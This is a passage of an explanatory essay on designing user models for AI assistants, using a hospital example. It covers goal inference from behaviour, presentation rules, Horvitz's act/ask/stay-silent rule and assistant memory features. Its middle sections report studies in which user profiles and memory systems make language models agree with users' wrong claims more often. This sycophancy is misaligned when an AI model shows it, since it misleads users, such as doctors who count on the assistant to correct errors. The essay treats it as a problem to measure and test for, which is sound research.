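This is a good argument against fitting a flexible user model to a few observations. If the hospital estimated a separate rate for each of ten findings from a doctor's own behaviour alone, it would need about 250 observations of her just to do as well as the population averages. But it is a weaker argument against user models in general. Unlike the blend, ordinary regression does not pull its estimates towards a sensible starting point, so it has more variance than necessary. Take-the-best also has to learn from data which clues are most reliable.

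Simple rules can also be the wrong choice. In one artificial setting that Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed, take-the-best had no bias but still predicted worse than a more elaborate version that took account of how the clues were related. They conclude that using any method means assuming something about the structure of its environment. A designer therefore has to test whether that assumption holds for the hospital's own doctors.

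### When behaviour does not reveal the goal

More data cannot correct a false assumption about how people act on their goals. Suppose a doctor orders a brain scan for nearly every patient with a headache. At least four explanations predict exactly the same orders:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To avoid missing a tumour at almost any cost | She weighs the options well |
| To order scans only where they are likely to help | She greatly overestimates how common tumours are |
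| Nothing in particular | She orders scans out of habit |
| To order as few scans as possible | She always does the opposite of what she wants |

The right help depends on why a user is concerned about tumours. The assistant should show her how rare they are if she overestimates the risk, but she may not need this information if she is simply very cautious.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goal. The paper describes a person by a goal and a planner, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two. For example, the planner could ignore the goal and always produce that behaviour. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the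 person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate an explanation. By this measure, "She wants nothing and does what she does" is hardly longer than a description of her behaviour. Reversing both her goal and her planner, as in the last row of the table, adds almost nothing to the length of a sensible explanation. A realistic account would also have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. They argue that this makes it longer than the absurd ones, though they don't prove this part.

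An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. The observer cannot learn these from observation alone. One example is that doctors generally want their patients to recover. People often agree about each other's goals, so they must share many such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of these assumptions, together with enough data, will let a machine work out the rest.

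The assistant can still predict the doctor's behaviour despite this result, because all four explanations predict equally well which finding she will open. The choice between them matters when the assistant tries to correct a mistake or help her in a new situation. Even what she says about her goals is a kind of behaviour, and the assistant has to assume that she usually means it.

### False assumptions about mistakes

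Inverse planning, the method that infers a goal from someone's actions, relies on a normative assumption that people tend to take easier routes to their goals. This is why one click on the medication list counted as strong evidence that the doctor was checking doses. If she opens that list first out of habit, the click isn't evidence of her goal. But with the earlier numbers, an assistant that saw her do so three times while working on the same patient, and treated each click as separate evidence, would become 99.8% sure that she was checking doses. A false assumption can therefore leave the assistant steadily confident in the wrong answer, without the jumps in its estimates that too little data would tend to cause.

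Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much harm this kind of mistake does. They simulated people with various biases, since nobody knows a real person's goals well enough to check whether an inference about them is right. They then inferred the simulated people's goals using the usual assumption that people choose better options more often but make random errors. When the errors were systematic, this sometimes did worse than making no inference at all.

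In one simulation, a short-sighted person chooses a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead to notice. An observer who assumes that people's mistakes are random concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much to that person as the large one. Similarly, if a tired doctor always orders the quickest test, an assistant may conclude that she prefers it and keep recommending it.

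Knowing the type of bias often let the observer make much better inferences, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength. Biased behaviour could also reveal more about preferences than perfectly rational behaviour would. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared a lot about speed pulled off the road to overtake, while the rest merged normally. Watching the far-sighted drivers revealed almost nothing about which of four preferences they had, while watching the most short-sighted drivers gave about as much information as narrowing the four possibilities to two.

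### How much a small error matters

No model of a person is perfect, so designers also need to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be arbitrarily close to their real behaviour in every situation, yet the inferred goal can have a squared error of more than half the maximum. However, the proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions the observer happened to see, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

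They also prove a more reassuring result. If behaviour changes smoothly enough with the goal, then on average:

squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the real ones. c measures how strongly behaviour depends on the goal. If c is 2, the squared error in the inferred goal is at most the error in the model, but if c is 0.02, it could be 100 times as large. A doctor who orders the same tests whatever she is trying to find out has a c close to zero, so even a small error in the model could lead to a large error in the inferred goal.

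Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The observer had to infer the landing pad's location from how they flew. People often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The more closely the observer's model matched this behaviour, the more accurately the observer located the pad, and small errors in the model never caused a sudden failure. But the researchers combined all ten players into one model and tested only one game.

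The two theoretical results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the right model of a person would make their goal clear, and ask what happens when the model is slightly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether behaviour alone can show which model is right.

Modest assumptions may therefore be enough for a narrow task. Collins and colleagues propose starting from the assumption that people do roughly the best they can within their limits. This is reasonable if the assistant only has to work out which of five scans a doctor wants to see, but much riskier if it has to decide whether she orders scans out of caution or because she misjudges the odds.

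If the assistant's predictions keep missing in the same direction, its user model may be wrong, particularly if the error does not shrink as it collects more data. Accurate predictions don't prove that the assistant has the goal right, so the designers should also test it in situations where competing explanations predict different behaviour. For example, they could show the doctor how rare tumours are in patients like hers. If she then orders fewer scans, she had probably been overestimating the risk, assuming she responds sensibly to information. The assistant should also leave some probability for goals that are not on its list, and fall back on the presentation rule when none of the listed goals predicts her behaviour well.

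### Profiles that make an assistant more agreeable

Even an accurate profile can cause problems such as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them when they shouldn't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about a user makes sycophancy worse. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each with a claim that called for some correction or caution. They compared the answers of 14 language models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user.

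| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then long technical text | +2.42 |
| Long technical text alone | −1.45 |

The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The other user's profile, which works much like the yoked control in the hospital's trial, had little effect, so the increase must come from the match between the profile and the message rather than from having a profile at all. The increase was almost the same at medium and high stakes, so the models did not become more careful when a mistake would matter more.

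Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed the messages to tempt the models into agreeing, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. They also wrote each message to suit a particular user, so the matching profile may have made a false claim look better supported.

Evidence from real users points in the same direction for some models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave models either the students' conversations or profiles based on them as background for giving personal advice. With a profile, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1. For Llama 4 Scout, it rose by 25% with the conversations but did not change significantly with the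 profiles. Background about the user therefore does not always increase sycophancy, so the hospital has to test the model it plans to use.

The way an assistant stores information may also matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that read earlier conversations directly with models that used a memory system, which extracts facts from conversations and retrieves them later. The memory systems made the models more sycophantic, and the extraction step contributed substantially. In the earlier tests with simulated programmers, drawing conclusions from old sessions helped a coding agent much more than searching the raw records. A summary can therefore help an assistant guess what users want while also making it worse at telling them they are wrong.

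To test for this, the hospital could give the assistant the same cases with and without the doctor's profile, with the doctor suggesting the wrong diagnosis in half of them and the right one in the rest. If the profile increases agreement only with wrong suggestions, it is harmful. If it increases agreement with both, the assistant is giving her opinion too much weight. Including correct suggestions also guards against overcorrection, because an assistant that disagreed with every suggestion would pass a test made up only of wrong ones.

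Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out of tasks that require factual correction. The hospital's assistant could therefore assess the diagnosis without the profile, then use the profile only to decide which findings the doctor still needs to see.

### Irrelevant facts and stereotypes

A profile may contain facts that are true but irrelevant to the question. If a doctor once mentioned that she was training for a marathon, the assistant has no reason to bring this up when she asks about a patient's heart rate. At best, doing so wastes her time. It is more serious when a personal fact changes the substance of an answer.

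Jain and colleagues found that when models could infer a student's political views from earlier conversations, their explanations of political topics reflected those views more closely, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. The students had not asked for explanations that matched their politics. Some may have preferred them, but someone trying to understand an issue may be better off with an explanation that doesn't depend on what they already think.

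An assistant can also make errors by stereotyping, which means treating a tendency in a group as a fact about an individual. This happened to the man who kept getting suggestions for dresses. Average accuracy can hide such errors. If a model is right about 95% of doctors but most of its mistakes concern older women, they get worse help despite the high average.

The designers can test for both problems by changing one fact in a profile at a time. Changing the doctor's gender should not affect which findings the assistant selects for the same patient, but changing whether she has read the blood result should. They should repeat each test several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. They should remove any characteristic from the profile that never improves the selection.

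### Privacy and manipulation

An assistant can also infer facts that users never chose to reveal. In Jain and colleagues' study, students rated how well models understood their political views from two weeks of ordinary conversations. Of these students, 45% rated Claude Sonnet 4's understanding as somewhat accurate, and 71% said the same of GPT 4.1 Mini's. Deleting explicit statements about politics might therefore not stop a model from inferring a user's views.

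In the hospital, the most useful personal information could also be the most sensitive. A record of which results a doctor forgot would help the assistant remind her, but a manager could use it to judge her performance, and a lawyer might ask for it after a mistake. If doctors expect this, they may start opening results to look diligent, which would make the record a less reliable guide to what they know. The hospital should decide who can see the model before it collects the data, because an accurate model makes this problem worse.

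The information in a user model can also help someone manipulate the user. If a company knows that a customer is worried about missing out, it can tell them that an offer is about to end. Unlike sycophancy, this may not look like agreement. A company can use an accurate model to mislead a customer and still leave them satisfied, so accuracy and user satisfaction are poor tests for manipulation. Designers also need to check whether users make decisions that serve their own goals, and whether users would still endorse those decisions if they knew how the assistant had chosen what to show them.

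### Harms that presentation rules avoid

An assistant that uses only presentation rules avoids some of these harms completely and others only in part.

| Harm | What the rules avoid | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged goals | Drawing false conclusions about one person | A rule may assume a goal that the user does not have |
| Sycophancy | Extra agreement caused by a profile | The language model may already be too agreeable |
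| Irrelevant personal facts | Bringing up facts from a profile | Some findings will still be irrelevant to some readers |
| Stereotyping | Storing labels for individuals | A language model may infer them from the conversation |
| Loss of privacy | Building up a personal profile | The system may still keep conversations and logs |
| Manipulation | Targeting one person's weaknesses | Order, framing and choice of options can steer everyone |

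Removing the profile does not remove sycophancy. When given no personal information, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested still agreed inappropriately with between 0.18% and 47.88% of the messages, depending on the model. Replacing some of these models would therefore make much more difference than removing the profile.

A general instruction can also make a model more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then trained a small model separately on criteria for 20 such values and on opposite criteria. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The researchers chose these values because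 they were likely to cause inappropriate agreement, so the result shows only that it can happen. That is still a good reason to be careful with a rule such as "be supportive", which needs no user model.

Presentation rules can also manipulate people. Liu gives the example of a student who asks for study resources and sees a free textbook, a reasonably priced course and an overpriced package that adds very little. The package makes the course look like a sensible compromise, and adding it requires no knowledge of the student. Liu suggests that systems check for such decoys and log the options they showed. In the hospital, a useful check would be to show doctors the same findings in a different order. If their decisions change, the order is influencing them, even though the assistant knows nothing about them.

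## Asking the user and keeping the model small

A hospital that worries about these harms can still have a user model if it keeps the model small. The assistant can ask the doctor for what it needs, store only what it will use, and stay silent when it has too little information.

### Shrinking the model

John Self, who worked on tutoring software, recommended much of this in *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling*, a 1988 conference paper. The problem was intractable because nobody could build a complete and correct model of a student. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS* (Thomson and Mitrovic, 2010) summarises his answer, which rests on the idea that a model's usefulness matters more than its completeness. Self advised designers to avoid guessing, diagnose only what they can treat, empathise with the student, and not pretend that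 the program knows everything.

An assistant can avoid guessing what its user knows by letting the user tell it. Suppose a colleague has told the doctor about this morning's potassium result. The assistant could try to infer this from her later orders, using estimates of how often doctors who know such a result act on it. With a button marked "I know this", she could tell the assistant in one tap, and it would only have to store her answer.

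An assistant's model of its user needs only the distinctions that change what the assistant does. For any finding, the doctor may have it in mind, may not have seen it, may have forgotten it or may have misread it. With ten findings, that makes 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible descriptions of her. If the assistant can only show a finding or leave it out, it can treat the last three cases alike, which leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If it could also explain how to read the result, it would need to keep "misread" separate. WatChat meets this standard despite its four billion possible mental models, because it has a different explanation for each misconception on its list.

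Empathy can also make the model smaller. Self wanted designers to treat a student's beliefs as reasonable from the student's point of view, rather than label them as bugs. A tutor that does this doesn't always need a catalogue of errors, because it can ask students what they expect to happen and then show them what actually happens. If the tutor also tells students that it may be wrong, they can correct it, so its model can be less accurate.

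Self was not arguing against user models. In a later paper, *The defining characteristics of intelligent tutoring systems research*, he described tutoring systems as the only computer-based learning systems that attempt to "care" about learners, meaning that they try to adapt to learners' needs.

### What users can tell you about themselves

Users may be wrong when they describe themselves. Thomson and Mitrovic distinguish four kinds of student model: hidden, open, editable and negotiable. Students don't know that a hidden model exists. They can look at an open model and change an editable one whenever they disagree with it. But students often misjudge how much they know, so their changes can make an editable model less accurate. With a negotiable model, a student who disagrees has to answer more questions, and the program adjusts its estimate based on the answers.

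CALMsystem, a program for primary-school children, asks each child to rate their own knowledge of a science topic and shows its own rating beside the child's. In a study of 25 children aged 10 and 11, those who could negotiate the ratings improved the accuracy of their self-assessments significantly more than those who could only look at them.

Thomson and Mitrovic added negotiation to a database design tutor that shows a student's knowledge of eight concepts as coloured bars. A student who thinks a bar is too low can click on it to get a question. A right answer raises the estimate, and repeated wrong answers lower it. Students still have to solve real problems to get credit for new material, so they can't get through the course by negotiation alone. The people who tried it found it useful and enjoyable, but the study didn't measure whether they learned more.

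Some evidence suggests that showing students a program's model of them improves learning. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) describes an experiment by Long and Aleven in which students assessed themselves, watched the program's estimates change as they worked, and helped choose the next problem. These students learned significantly more. Practicing self-assessment may have mattered as much as seeing the estimates, since the program also aimed to improve self-assessment.

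A hospital can't realistically test a consultant every time she claims to know something, so its assistant can ask mainly about things she knows best, such as what she is trying to find out or whether she has already spoken to the patient's family. If she says she has seen the scan, the assistant can at least check the log to confirm that she opened it. Her opinion of her own skill at reading kidney results is harder to check, so the assistant should give it less weight.

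Users also have to know when to ask for help. Research on face-to-face tutoring suggests that weaker students are the most likely to lose out when a tutor waits for them to ask. A doctor who has never heard that lithium can build up in the body won't ask about it. Sometimes the assistant has to speak first, and VanLehn (1987) points out in *Student Modelling* that giving unrequested advice at the right moment requires knowing something about the person's state.

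### Act, ask or stay silent

To decide whether to act, ask or do nothing, the assistant may need only one number, the probability that the user wants help. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for using it. Horvitz developed the rule for LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability, p, that they would want to schedule something. Depending on p, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

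The rule is to choose whichever option has the highest expected utility. In the hospital, suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. The assistant can fill in a lower dose, ask whether she wants one, or stay silent. These scores are invented:

| Option | Help wanted | Help not wanted | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −1 | 2p − 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9p − 0.1 |
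| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than staying silent when 0.9p − 0.1 is more than 0, which means p is above 0.11. Filling in the lower dose is better than asking when 2p − 1 is more than 0.9p − 0.1, which means p is above 0.82. So the assistant should stay silent if there is a 5% chance that the doctor wants the lower dose, ask if the chance is 40%, and fill it in if the chance is 90%.

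A detailed user model is less valuable when the assistant can ask. If p is 0.5 and the assistant can't ask, it averages 0 whether it acts or stays silent. An assistant that always knew what the doctor wanted would average 0.5, by acting only in the half of cases where she wanted help. Asking her one question averages 0.35, or 70% of the benefit of perfect knowledge, as long as she answers correctly.

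The user model also doesn't have to be very precise. It could move p from 0.3 to 0.7 without making any difference, because the assistant should ask in both cases. Precision matters near the two thresholds, and their position depends on the situation:

- If the doctor might sign a changed dose without noticing it, an unwanted change could score −5 instead of −1. The assistant should then ask until p reaches 0.96.
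- If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted question could score −0.4 instead of −0.1. Asking is then the best choice only when p is between 0.33 and 0.75.
- If an unwanted question scores −0.8, asking is never better than the best alternative.

Horvitz gives similar reasons for moving the thresholds. Unwanted action does more harm when the user is focused on another task, and failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. Designers don't need to calculate any of this exactly. LookOut had default settings, and users could change the scores or set the two thresholds themselves.

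It could also offer less help when it is less certain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a proposed meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user choose. The hospital assistant could similarly display the kidney result beside the prescription without changing the dose. This would help a doctor who wants to adjust the dose herself, and if the assistant had misjudged what she wanted, she would lose only the moment it took to glance at the result.

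LookOut's user model was small. One part was a text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, that could keep learning from the user's actions. A second part estimated how long people wanted to read a message before they would welcome help, which was longer for longer messages. Horvitz collected timing data from several users but does not report testing whether LookOut saved people time or annoyed them less than a fixed rule.

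### What the Office Assistant left out

Before LookOut, Horvitz worked on Lumière, a Microsoft research project that inferred what people using office software were trying to do. It estimated the probability of different goals from the state of the program, the user's sequence of actions and the words in their request for help.

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) explains how much of this reached the Office Assistant, the animated helper in Microsoft Office 97 that many people remember as a paperclip. The research version could keep a lasting profile of a user's competence and assess whether an interruption was worthwhile. The shipped version kept no such profile, considered only a few recent actions, and did not combine them with the words of a request. It used simple rules, rather than the probability that the user needed help, to determine when to offer unrequested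 tips.

Many people disliked the paperclip, and it has become a standard warning against assistants that guess what their users want. But the version they disliked lacked the parts of Lumière that were meant to prevent bad guesses and badly timed interruptions. People might have disliked the full version too, since it could have interrupted them less often and still been wrong. For the hospital, this means that simple rules for when to interrupt can be as irritating as a bad user model.

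### Whether questions help or annoy

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that takes charge of a task and turns to the user only for what it lacks. When planning a trip, for example, it asks about preferences, trade-offs such as cost against comfort, and which of several workable plans to follow. Self might have approved of these questions, because the answers depend on the user and can change the plan.

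The experiment had 32 participants. Half planned trips and half wrote story outlines, and everyone spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with an ordinary one. Both assistants used GPT-4o, now an old model. Tang and colleagues report better results with the assistant that asked questions, and lower perceived workload on the kind of task where AI usually has the advantage.

This result is promising, but the questions may not have caused it. The assistant also divided up the work, followed guidelines for a friendly and encouraging tone, and drew on profiles that people had filled in the day before. Participants knew they were in a study and had set aside time for it, so they may have been more patient with questions than a doctor who has one minute to read ten findings.

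Other evidence is thin. Researchers tested ToM-SWE on simulated programmers whose impatience they had written in, so the tests don't show how real programmers react to questions. *Is That Clear?* suggests that answering an assistant's questions doesn't necessarily make users check its response more carefully.

The hospital could check whether each question is useful by recording how often doctors answer it, how often they dismiss it, and how often the answer changes what the assistant shows. If doctors usually answer a question the same way, that answer can become the default. If the answers vary but never change what the assistant shows, the designers should remove the question, because the assistant can't act on the answers.

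### A model for one decision

Even a small set of questions becomes hard to manage when an assistant works with someone for months, because the designers can't predict everything that might come up. People have the same problem with each other. Collins, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, point out that existing models of how we reason about other minds would take more time and memory than people have. They suggest that people may instead build small theories of a partner, just detailed enough to make sense of the current situation, and revise them as it changes. Partners can also close gaps in their knowledge of each other by talking.

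This is a hypothesis about people, and Collins, Wong and colleagues don't test an assistant built on it. Such an assistant would start from the decision the doctor faces rather than from the doctor herself. When she opens the record of the confused patient with a tremor, it might create a theory with a single unknown, whether she has connected the tremor to the lithium prescription. It would look for evidence about that and ignore her age, specialty and working memory capacity. Once she had decided, it could delete most of what it had inferred.

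| What it stores | Example | When it deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| An open question about the doctor | Has she connected the tremor to lithium? | After the decision |
| Evidence that bears on the question | She has opened the kidney result but not the old prescription | After the decision |
| Something the two have agreed | "The usual bloods" means five particular tests | When she changes it |

The last row is there because long-term partners often develop their own vocabulary, as Collins and colleagues note. An assistant that forgot everything about its user would have to ask every morning what "the usual bloods" meant.

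A temporary model contains less information that could leak than a permanent profile does, and an inference about the doctor from one patient's case can't become a lasting label. But an assistant that deletes its evidence after each decision will never notice that she often overlooks old prescriptions. It may also model the wrong problem. If she doesn't trust the kidney result, a model whose only unknown is about lithium won't show that.

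Creating these theories on demand would probably require a language model to propose what is relevant. Xu and colleagues' method could then score the hypotheses against what the doctor says. Nobody has yet compared this arrangement with a permanent profile in a setting like the hospital.

### Memories and guidelines in everyday assistants

Some widely used assistants already store information about users and let them correct it. In 2024, OpenAI added saved memories to ChatGPT, a list of facts that users could inspect and delete. In 2025, it also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations, a form of memory that was harder to inspect item by item. Anthropic gave Claude a memory the same year, as a written summary that users could read and edit. Claude kept a separate summary for each project, which limited how far information from one kind of work could affect another.

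In Thomson and Mitrovic's terms, the saved facts and the summary are editable rather than negotiable. Editing works well for a preference such as "use metric units", because the user decides what they prefer. It is less reliable for a claim such as "I am an expert in statistics", because the user can add it without answering any questions about statistics. A corrected profile can also still make an assistant too agreeable.

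Both companies also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, and it can often make a reasonable guess and state its assumptions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, partly defines helpfulness by a person's immediate request, their deeper goals and standards they may not have mentioned. It directs Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous.

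These guidelines resemble Horvitz's rule without the numbers. The assistant has to estimate what the user wants and how much a question would bother them, so the guidelines depend on whatever implicit user model it has. Judging how long an answer should be also depends on this user model. The Model Spec favours thorough answers without redundant text, but a definition that is redundant for a hormone specialist may be necessary for a first-year student.
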